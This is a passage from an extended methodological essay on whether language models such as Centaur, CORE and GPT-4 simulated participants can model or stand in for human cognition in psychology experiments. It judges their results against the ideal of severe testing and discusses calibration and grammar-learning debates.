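The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, and contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

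Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability Centaur gave to each choice these people made, given the transcript up to that point. They compared Centaur with Llama without the extra training and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each suited to particular kinds of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table converts some of their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's choices.

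| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task, third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The new story replaced spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets. The third option was an extra source of reward in a task that originally had two. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, and it beat Llama in every test. Its success in logical reasoning may be less impressive than it looks. The problems came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these problems also had five, guessing evenly would have given each answer a 20% probability.

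The comparison with the specialised models was also somewhat uneven. Binz and colleagues gave each model one set of parameters for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts them at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit these models to each person separately.

Centaur can help researchers improve a theory even if it works nothing like a mind. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. One proposed rule, generated by another language model, was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised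 rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted the data as well as Centaur did and is simple enough to understand.

Binz and colleagues describe a model like Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say researchers should next try to turn it into one. Pirolli (2025) says in *Not Even Wrong* that they called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an earlier version of the paper. Pirolli thinks Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also criticises the published paper for treating a match in behaviour as a sign that Centaur and people share underlying mechanisms.

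### How much the tests risked

Some matches between a model and people are almost guaranteed. Suppose people rate 20 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the statements describe outgoing people ("I am talkative") and half describe reserved people ("I am quiet"), so researchers reverse the scores for the reserved half. People average 3.3 and a language model averages 3.2, but a program that answers at random would average 3. A program that agrees with everything by answering 4 would also average 3, because reversing the scores turns half of its 4s into 2s.

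Average personality scores are often near the middle of the scale, so almost any responder would come close to them. The relationship between answers is a better test. People who call themselves talkative seldom call themselves quiet, whereas random answers to the two statements would be unrelated.

Centaur's tests were harder than this, but some were much riskier than others. People in the same experiment tend to behave alike, so any system flexible enough to learn their habits should predict the next participant fairly well. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. One with 0.6 billion parameters, suitably trained, predicted new participants as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur.

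New experiments were a riskier test, because patterns learned from one task may not apply to another. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 models did better than the best model without the extra training. By contrast, Centaur's training improved its predictions on tasks that were new to it by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a larger collection of experiments that they assembled.

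These results are good evidence that Centaur learned something general about how people behave in experiments. They are weaker evidence that it works the way the human mind does, because a system that works differently might have learned the same regularities. A severe test of resemblance needs a situation where such a system would probably give a different answer from people.

### The same parts in a new arrangement

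The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers rarely create such situations. Much of their criticism concerned vision. Neural networks can identify objects in images about as well as people, and many researchers infer that the networks do it in a similar way. In her blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo describes an experiment that challenges this inference.

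People and a network learn from labelled examples to sort objects into categories. The category depends on how an object's parts are arranged, such as which part is on top, but nobody tells the learners this. When they see a new object with the familiar parts in the familiar arrangement, people and the network agree on its category. When the experimenters swap the top and bottom parts, people change their answer but the network doesn't.

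In training, the parts alone predicted the category, so the network could do well even if it ignored the arrangement. Thousands more objects of the usual kind would only have produced more agreement. The rearranged objects revealed the difference because they separated two cues that had always gone together.

Mayo suggests calling this a falsifying result instead of a negative one. A non-significant difference may mean only that a study was too small, but here the network clearly responded to something other than what people respond to. The result counts against that network and others that fail in the same way. A later network might pass, especially if its training included rearranged objects. Mayo doubts that correcting a network's answers would show that it relies on what people rely on. Researchers would need another test that the new training had not prepared it for.

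### 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) made a similar case against Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They welcomed Psych-101 as a resource but argued that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it.

One test by Bowers and colleagues measured digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after seeing or hearing a list. People manage about seven. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers reports that Centaur could often recall 256. The team also tried a task in which people respond as fast as they can to a series of signals. Centaur responded accurately with a reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time they asked for.

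Centaur can copy the digits because the list is still in the text it is processing, whereas a person has to hold the list in memory. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the original evaluation used lists of only a certain length, on which Centaur predicted people's answers better than a specialised model did. On lists near the human limit, a model could learn from transcripts how often people make mistakes without having a similar limit itself. Testing it on a list of 256 digits shows whether it has the limit or only imitates its effects.

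The reaction times are less informative about how well Centaur predicts ordinary behaviour, because the instructions were absurd. But they suggest that Centaur generates a reaction time the way it generates any other text, with no connection to how long any mental process would take.

Bowers says that *Nature*, which had published the Centaur paper, declined to publish the criticism. He quotes the editor as saying that Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it "is not a theory", and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Another journal, *eLife*, objected that the criticism depended on one result, which might change with different training. Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. He added that the published model had failed, even if another might pass.

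The editor's reply is a reasonable defence of Centaur as a forecasting tool, since few experiments ask people to remember 256 digits, but it doesn't support the claim that Centaur works as people do. A model of human memory should get the limit right. If Centaur has no such limit, its accuracy on short lists cannot show that it remembers as people do. The point about training is also correct, but if more training can make a model stop at seven digits, stopping at seven will not show that it has a humanlike memory.

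Bowers believes that journals and conferences prefer studies that report similarities between networks and people. He mentions a set of vision tests for comparing networks with people in controlled experiments, which two leading AI conferences rejected a total of three times. If he is right, the published record exaggerates the resemblance, much as Meehl thought selective publication exaggerated the success of psychological theories. But a few rejections are weak evidence of a general bias, and Bowers also mentions a recent competition that invited researchers to design tests that models would fail.

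### Letting the model run alone

In most of its tests, Centaur saw a person's real choices up to that point and predicted only the next one. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can make a model look better than it is. A person might play 100 turns on two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping halfway through. Someone who notices the swap might switch machines once and otherwise stay put. The rule "people repeat their last choice" would then correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that played by this rule would never switch machines.

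Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this, feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur had predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama had, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more like the learner. They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not trained on. In this test, people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following old rules, and abandoned correct ones, considerably more often than people do.

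Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur run alone, which they regarded as a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. In the *horizon task*, people get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. Exploring the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. An equivalence test showed that these averages were within 3 points of each other, a wide margin of about one standard deviation in each direction. Binz and colleagues also estimated that Centaur explored about as much as people did.

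Namazova and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the same task. They measured how often Centaur chose the better machine on each turn. Unlike people, Centaur showed no difference between short and long games, and it did not show a comparable improvement over the turns. This is compatible with similar average earnings, because quite different sequences of choices can earn the same amount. The two accounts of how Centaur explores are harder to reconcile.

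### Whether Centaur uses the task

Centaur might also predict people's choices from patterns in their earlier ones, such as a tendency to alternate, without using much information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the choices, Centaur predicted better than those models on two.

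Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, although it did best with the original text. Centaur ignored an order to answer "J", but this is weak evidence for their conclusion. The rest of the transcript showed a participant who kept choosing other letters, so a sensible forecaster would also have ignored the order.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained as they removed information.

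| What the model could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and the feedback they got | −12% |
| Choices alone | −26% |

The negative figures mean the models did worse than guessing. So instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models relied heavily on what participants saw and the feedback they got. This is good evidence against the idea that past choices alone explain these models' success. It doesn't show how much information a model needs, because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in training, and a model trained on them might have done better. The models Oh and Gobet tested were also smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

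A model that uses the right information may still not process it as people do. Oh and Gobet say that such models are not theories of cognition. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that researchers can see how much a theory could improve.

### A much smaller model

Two of Centaur's creators, Binz and Schulz, have since built a very different model called CORE, which combines several established psychological principles (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). Its layers of memory store prediction errors, much as the delta rule does, and forget at rates that depend on the context. It has about 450,000 parameters, roughly one for every 150,000 in Centaur.

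Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 137 experiments from 62 studies and tested it on participants whose data they had left out of the training. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the studies. That comparison favoured CORE, because it had trained on other people from every experiment, while Centaur had trained on only some of the experiments. For a fairer comparison, Binz and Schulz trained a standard network, similar in design to those behind language models, on the same data as CORE. CORE predicted choices better than this network in all 62 studies.

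Binz and Schulz call a good fit necessary but not sufficient, so they also ran CORE on its own and checked whether it reproduced 67 effects from the original experiments. It reproduced 50. It did best on exploration and learning from rewards, and worst on language and social judgement, probably because it contains no information from outside the experiments. It also failed to reproduce some signs of planning, for which it has no mechanism.

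Most of these successful predictions were not very risky individually. Binz and Schulz usually counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, and CORE had trained on data from the same experiments. A version with only one layer of memory, which they considered too simple to learn within an experiment, still reproduced 22 effects. The full model reproduced 50, so the extra layers clearly help, but this does not show that people have them.

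CORE also weakens the argument that Centaur resembles the mind because it predicts people accurately. Centaur, a huge language model, and CORE, a tiny memory model, have very different designs, yet both can predict people well. They cannot both work as people do unless the resemblance is very abstract. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not, and that some of its parts lack a theoretical basis.

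### Similarities and differences

A model can match people on average and still differ from them on nearly every question. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) studied a game in which a listener guesses which object a speaker has in mind from a one-word description. If the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue", the listener should lean towards the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Participants played the listener in some rounds and chose the speaker's word in others.

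Franke and colleagues gave 100 versions of the game, with different objects and word orders, to 302 people and to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The model's probability of choosing the best answer varied widely between versions, in ways that people's answers did not. A simple theory of how speakers and listeners reason about each other fitted the human answers without assuming any such variation. Each version had only about six human answers for each role, but the statistical check allowed for that.

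They then averaged the model's answers across versions in three ways. One average matched people both as speakers and as listeners, but the other two did not match listeners. A researcher who reported only the successful average could have concluded that GPT-3.5 plays the game as people do. Much better models have since replaced it, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but averages could hide the same problem in any model.

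*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) compared language models with a specific theory of human choice. In this theory, people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, then give more weight to quality if it is a treat and to price if it is a necessity. Suppose a fancy jam scores 20 points higher for quality than a plain one and costs $3 more. In a farm shop, someone might see jam as a treat, give each point a weight of 1 and each dollar a weight of 5, and buy the fancy jam because 20 is more than 15. In a convenience store, the same person might see jam as a necessity, raise the weight on each dollar to 8, and buy the plain jam because 20 is less than 24.

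Sun and colleagues gave 12 models about 140,000 such choices, with cues that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. All 12 chose the expensive product more often when the cue suggested a treat, as people do. To see why, they varied price and quality slightly and estimated how much weight ten of the models gave to each, using five kinds of cue. The theory predicts that a treat makes buyers both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue showed both changes. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the other, 25% would have shown both.

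They conclude that the models' mechanisms differ from people's. They argue that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, although similar behaviour does not imply shared ones. Popper and Meehl emphasised the same asymmetry between failed and successful predictions, and in both cases the inference from a difference or failure depends on other assumptions. The study had no human participants, so its conclusion assumes that the theory is right about people and that these cues would have changed people's weights. Two people whose minds work in the same way can also choose differently because they have had different experiences.

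Similarities can also count for more than this rule suggests if other mechanisms would rarely produce them. For instance, people trying to remember a list of letters tend to confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V, even when they have seen the list but not heard it. If a model that had never trained on memory experiments or descriptions of them made the same mistakes, the similarity would be hard to dismiss, particularly if the model also lost track after about seven letters.

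## Does a language model's agreement support a theory about people?

Suppose a psychologist believes that remembering a favour makes people generous because it leaves them feeling in debt. In her experiment, people who write about a favour they received give more to charity afterwards than people who write about an ordinary day. She gives the same instructions to a language model and tells it to answer as various people would. These *simulated participants* also give more after writing about a favour.

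By Bayes' theorem, the model's answers support her theory only if they were more likely to come out this way with the theory true than with it false. Say the theory has a probability of .30 after the human experiment, and the model reproduces 80% of real effects whatever causes them. After the simulation, the theory's probability is:

(.30 × .80) / (.30 × .80 + .70 × .80) = .30

The simulation doesn't favour her theory over the view that pleasant memories simply put people in a good mood. It might make her more confident that people give more after remembering a favour, which would be useful if her experiment was small. But that is only the statistical hypothesis, and both explanations predict it.

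### Agreement without the theory

The model may have learned the result from its training text. *Training-data leakage* occurs when that text includes the experiments that researchers later use to test the model. An early paper on simulated participants, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, warned that a model "may simply repeat the prior data", and acknowledged that this is hard to prevent when someone else has trained the model on a huge amount of text. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) offers a way to detect leakage in economic forecasts by estimating how likely each question is to have been in the training text, then checking whether the model is more accurate on the questions with higher estimates.

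A model that has never encountered the experiment can still reproduce its result, because it has learned from novels and advice columns in which people repay kindness. Questionnaires have the same problem. Someone who agrees with "I dread parties" will probably agree with "I avoid crowds", and a model can learn this from how people use the words. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), GPT-4 predicted the pattern of people's answers before any of them had responded. GPT-4 can't have copied those answers, but it could have relied on associations in ordinary language.

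The text that language models learn from also contains stereotypes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models answered questions as members of particular social groups. The answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected members to say than to what members said themselves. A simulation's results can therefore agree with a theory because both reflect the same popular belief.

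The psychologist may also have changed the wording of the prompt, the personal details or the model itself until the effect appeared. If each of five versions had an even chance of producing the effect, at least one would do so 97% of the time. Different versions of a prompt tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but each attempt takes only minutes. Meehl had the same worry about pilot studies. One remedy is to choose the prompt using some experiments and test it on others, as Benjamin Manning and John Horton did in 2025.

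### A hundred thousand answers

Meehl's 1967 paradox was that a guess about the direction of an effect becomes easier to confirm as studies become more powerful. The cost of recruiting people has limited this problem, but simulated answers are so cheap that a researcher can collect almost as many as they want.

Suppose the model agrees to donate 41% of the time after a favour and 40% after an ordinary day, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. With 100,000 answers per condition, its standard error is √(1/100,000 + 1/100,000), or about 0.0045 standard deviations. The table shows how often a prediction would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level if its direction were chosen by coin toss.

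| Answers per condition | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Chance that a guessed direction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | .05 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | .13 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | .50 |

The point null is even less plausible for a model than for people. A model gives each possible reply a probability, and changing almost any word of the prompt will change these probabilities slightly. A researcher who can inspect the probabilities can see that they differ without a significance test.

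Repeated answers to one prompt all come from the same set of probabilities, so these answers also aren't equivalent to answers from 100,000 people. Collecting more of them is like rolling one die repeatedly, which shows precisely how that die is weighted but nothing about other dice. People differ in income, upbringing and much else, and repeating a prompt doesn't reproduce those differences.

The psychologist could instead write 20 descriptions of different people for each condition and collect 5,000 answers to each. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 among answers to the same description and 0.2 among the average answers to different descriptions. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.063, roughly 14 times as large as before. Her 100,000 answers per condition give only as much precision as about 500 independent ones, and collecting more answers to the same descriptions would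 hardly help. Adding descriptions would improve precision, but the answers would still share any errors the model makes about everyone.

Getting the same result again doesn't remove those errors either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated in three weekly waves. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without reproducing people's results equally well.

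### Attempts to reproduce human experiments

In one of the largest attempts, *Can AI replace human subjects?* (2024), Ziyan Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 154 psychological experiments. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reviews a similar media psychology project that used Claude 3.5 to simulate over 19,000 people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations, such as how waiting times affect what customers buy.

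| Human results | Model | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 618 main effects in psychology | GPT-4 | 76% |
| 138 interactions in psychology | GPT-4 | 47% |
| 133 effects in media psychology | Claude 3.5 | 68% |
| Nine operations experiments | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 7 of 9 |
| Nine operations experiments | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3 of 9 |

In an interaction, the effect of one influence depends on another, as it would if favours affected only people with money to spare. Theories often differ in the interactions they predict, so GPT-4's lower score on interactions is a serious weakness.

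GPT-4 also produced a significant effect in about 72% of the cases where the original studies had found none, which makes its results on the main effects less impressive. A significant simulated result was almost as common when people had not shown an effect as when they had. A significant result in the predicted direction is more informative. If the unexpected effects were equally likely to go either way, such a result would occur in 36% of the cases where people had shown no effect, compared with 76% where they had, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Some of the unexpected effects may also have been real effects that the human studies were too small to detect.

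A later version of the project covered 156 experiments and several models. Hullman and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

The effect sizes matched poorly. Only 19% of GPT-4's 95% confidence intervals in the 2024 version contained the original estimate. If two equally large studies measured the same effect, one study's interval would contain the other's estimate about 83% of the time. Most of GPT-4's effects were larger than the published human effects, which may themselves have been exaggerated. In *LLMs in the Lab*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all reproduced the direction of human effects on a mathematics task and a social judgement task.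 The sizes depended on the model, and Gemini's were consistently too large.

One reason simulated effects are large is that models' answers often vary less than people's. Suppose a favour raises willingness to donate by half a point on a 7-point scale, both in people and in the simulation. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect is 0.33 standard deviations. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the same half-point is 0.67 standard deviations. The raw differences between groups can also be too large. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

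This exaggeration also makes the "good enough" range a weaker safeguard. A range of ±0.2 standard deviations would exclude a background difference of 0.15 in people, but it would not exclude that difference if the model doubled it to 0.30.

### Accurate forecasts

Supporters of simulation have better evidence than counts of significant results. In July 2026, *Nature* published a study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the results, at about .85 in a 2024 version of the study. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, called the strong correlation "striking". GPT-4 predicted experiments that were unpublished when its training ended about as accurately as the others, so leakage of results into its training data is not a good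 explanation for its success.

GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones, but researchers can correct for a consistent exaggeration. If GPT-4 predicts that one message will raise support for a policy by 8 percentage points and another by 4, reasonable estimates would be 4 and 2. Bickley also notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

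Language models have made other good forecasts too. For *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated .89 with the results, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and .07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 published experiments in real-world settings, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

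Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts that simulated participants can replace real ones. But he calls language models "excellent" for prediction, citing new research by Eva Vivalt. She found that the models could forecast the results of registered economic trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Many of these forecasts came from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so current models may be more accurate.

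Some researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals. In one project, models used long interviews with about 1,000 people to predict each person's answers to a survey. The models matched those answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not replicate the views of the people they represented.

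If forecasts are accurate, a charity with 50 possible appeals could simulate all of them and test the best five on people. Researchers could also use simulations to find confusing instructions or decide which old experiments to repeat. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* describes the work of Jacy Reese Anthis, who is optimistic about simulation despite its biases and its difficulty with new settings. Small effects are harder to forecast. In one project that Hullman and colleagues discuss, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

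None of these successes shows why people behave as they do. A model could forecast donations well enough for the charity without helping the psychologist choose between debt and good mood as explanations.

### When simulated answers count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues object to the common practice of showing that a language model matches people in a few experiments and then using it to replace people in others. They draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions that would make this substitution valid.

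One condition is that the training text contains none of the experiments to which the researcher wants to generalise. Otherwise the model's accuracy on familiar experiments may exaggerate its accuracy on new ones. To meet this condition, researchers can use a model with public training data or study situations that arose after its training ended. They seldom check, though. In a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one tested models' predictions for new scenarios against human forecasts.

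The other condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this. Suppose supporters of two equally large political parties each give £20 to charity on average, but the model predicts £21 for one party and £19 for the other. Its errors are only 5% and average zero, yet the simulation shows a £2 gap that does not exist. More simulated answers would make this false gap more statistically significant. In one computer demonstration, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

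Nobody can check this second condition without knowing how people would have answered. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who was confident of it would not need the simulation. They therefore see simulation without human data as a way to explore ideas and improve designs, not to confirm hypotheses.

When researchers do want to use simulated answers in an estimate, Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses a sample of real people to correct the model's errors. In one version, the estimate of an average is:

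human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for others)

Suppose 500 people give an average of £10.00. The model predicts an average of £14.00 for those people and £13.60 for 50,000 others from the same population. Its predictions are far too high, but they suggest that the 500 people give 40p more than average. If λ is 1, the researcher subtracts the full 40p, which gives a corrected estimate of £9.60. The researcher chooses a smaller λ if the model's predictions contain little information about people's answers.

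The method still works when the model is inaccurate, but it then adds little precision. In a study of moral dilemmas, David Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. This was as precise as using at most 11,275 human decisions, so it took at least 78 simulated decisions to match each extra human one. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software to help researchers choose a method of this kind and divide their budget between people and simulations.

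Calibration solves a statistical problem but does not address Meehl's concern that predictions are not risky enough. A directional prediction, such as that people donate more after remembering a favour, is no riskier when the size of the increase is estimated more precisely. Hullman and colleagues cite Meehl on this point and note that most uses of language models in behavioural science do not solve the problem of weak tests.

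### Learning grammar without innate constraints

Language models could provide more direct evidence about theories of what can be learned. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born with constraints on the grammars they consider. For example, English speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" Children could in principle learn to move the first auxiliary verb instead, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?", but they do not seem to consider this rule seriously.

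Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. They learned to produce grammatical sentences even though, in Piantadosi's view, their design places relatively few constraints on what they can learn. A single success would refute the claim that no such system could ever learn grammar from examples. This inference is *modus tollens*, and it doesn't require the model to resemble a child in any other way.

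But Chomsky's argument is about learning from the amount of language a child hears. In a comment on Mayo's blog, Error Statistics, Bowers summarises his 2025 review of a dozen or more studies that used language models to challenge the idea of innate constraints. He found no severe tests among them. Researchers had given the models orders of magnitude more data than a child gets, easier tasks, extra information or a short-term memory for hundreds or thousands of words.

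A language model can be trained on far more language than a child hears. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts models' training data into years of childhood, assuming that a child hears about 30,000 words a day and that each token, the unit of text a model processes, is roughly one word.

| Training text | Tokens | Equivalent experience |
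|---|---|---|
| CHILDES, recordings of speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| BabyLM, larger version | 100 million | 9 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9 trillion | about 820,000 years |

Piantadosi expects models to learn from much smaller datasets as training methods improve. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that such a model would succeed only because its design contained useful constraints. They cite an experiment in which several kinds of network trained on the same ambiguous examples, and some learned a rule based on the structure of a sequence while others learned one based on its order. The networks must therefore have had different built-in tendencies, though nobody had given them a grammar.

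A network's built-in constraints are a good reason not to call it a blank slate, but they may not be specific to language. A general preference for nested patterns, for instance, would be a much weaker innate endowment than a set of grammatical principles. Children can also see what people are talking about and talk with them, which most of these models cannot do, so the comparison is not completely fair even when both receive the same number of words.

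Ziv and colleagues considered whether language models could stand in for a learner with weaker linguistic constraints than Chomsky's theory requires. They tested eight models on three grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences that differed slightly. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the grammatical continuation a higher probability, however small the difference. This criterion was lenient, because a coin toss would be right on half of the pairs. Ziv and colleagues concluded that, for these patterns, current models do not support the idea of a less constrained learner. Kodner and colleagues add that models can do well on some tests of this kind by exploiting accidental clues in the sentences.

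In a more severe test, researchers would train a model on no more speech than a child hears and give it a humanlike memory. They would choose in advance sentence patterns that appear too rarely in the training data to reveal the grammatical rule behind them, and check that the model could not guess the answers from word frequencies. If the model learned the rule anyway, people who think learning requires innate grammatical constraints would have to explain how. A failure would be less informative, because a differently designed model might succeed.

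### A riskier test of the theory about favours

The psychologist's theory is about people's motives, so training a model to reproduce their answers does not test it. She needs an experiment in which a sense of debt and a good mood would lead to different donations. If people remember a favour they have already repaid, a sense of debt should make little difference to how much they give. The memory should still be pleasant, so the mood theory predicts that they will give about as much as people who remember an unpaid favour.

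She could make the prediction riskier by specifying how large the effects should be. She might first measure how strongly unpaid favours make people feel in debt, and use a separate experiment to estimate how much that feeling affects donations. Suppose she then predicts that an unpaid favour will raise donations by £0.80 to £1.20, and a repaid one by less than £0.20. Before recruiting participants, she would record both ranges and check that the study would be large enough to distinguish them.

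A researcher who wants to simulate her experiment with a language model should use one whose training ended before the study, and keep the materials private until she has recorded the model's predictions. She should fix the model, prompt and method of analysis before running the simulation. Otherwise she could keep adjusting the simulation until its results matched her prediction, even though the human results were new.

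The model's agreement would still support her theory only if its disagreement would have counted against the theory. If simulated participants gave just as much after a repaid favour, she would probably conclude that the model was wrong about people. That might be reasonable, but under Chis-Ciure's rule she could not then count a successful simulation as support. She could learn more by building two simple models, one that tracks favours owed and one that tracks mood, and comparing their predictions with what people do. The models would show what each theory implies, and people's behaviour would provide the evidence.

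An ordinary language model can also help show how risky the psychologist's prediction is. As with human forecasts, her success deserves less credit if a usually accurate model predicted the same direction, and more if it predicted the opposite. The same applies to the size of the effect. Her precise figures are less impressive than they seemed if the model, after correction for its usual overestimates, already forecasts a rise of about £1 for unpaid favours and almost none for repaid ones.

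Experiments on which the theory and the model disagree are therefore especially worth running. The comparison is fair only if the model's forecast doesn't come from the theory. A model trained on many articles about favours and debt might predict her result because psychologists had already proposed her explanation, and her theory would then get too little credit for a bold prediction. To prevent this, researchers can restrict the model's training to text written before anyone proposed the theory. Human forecasters who already believe a theory create the same problem, but researchers can't make them forget it.
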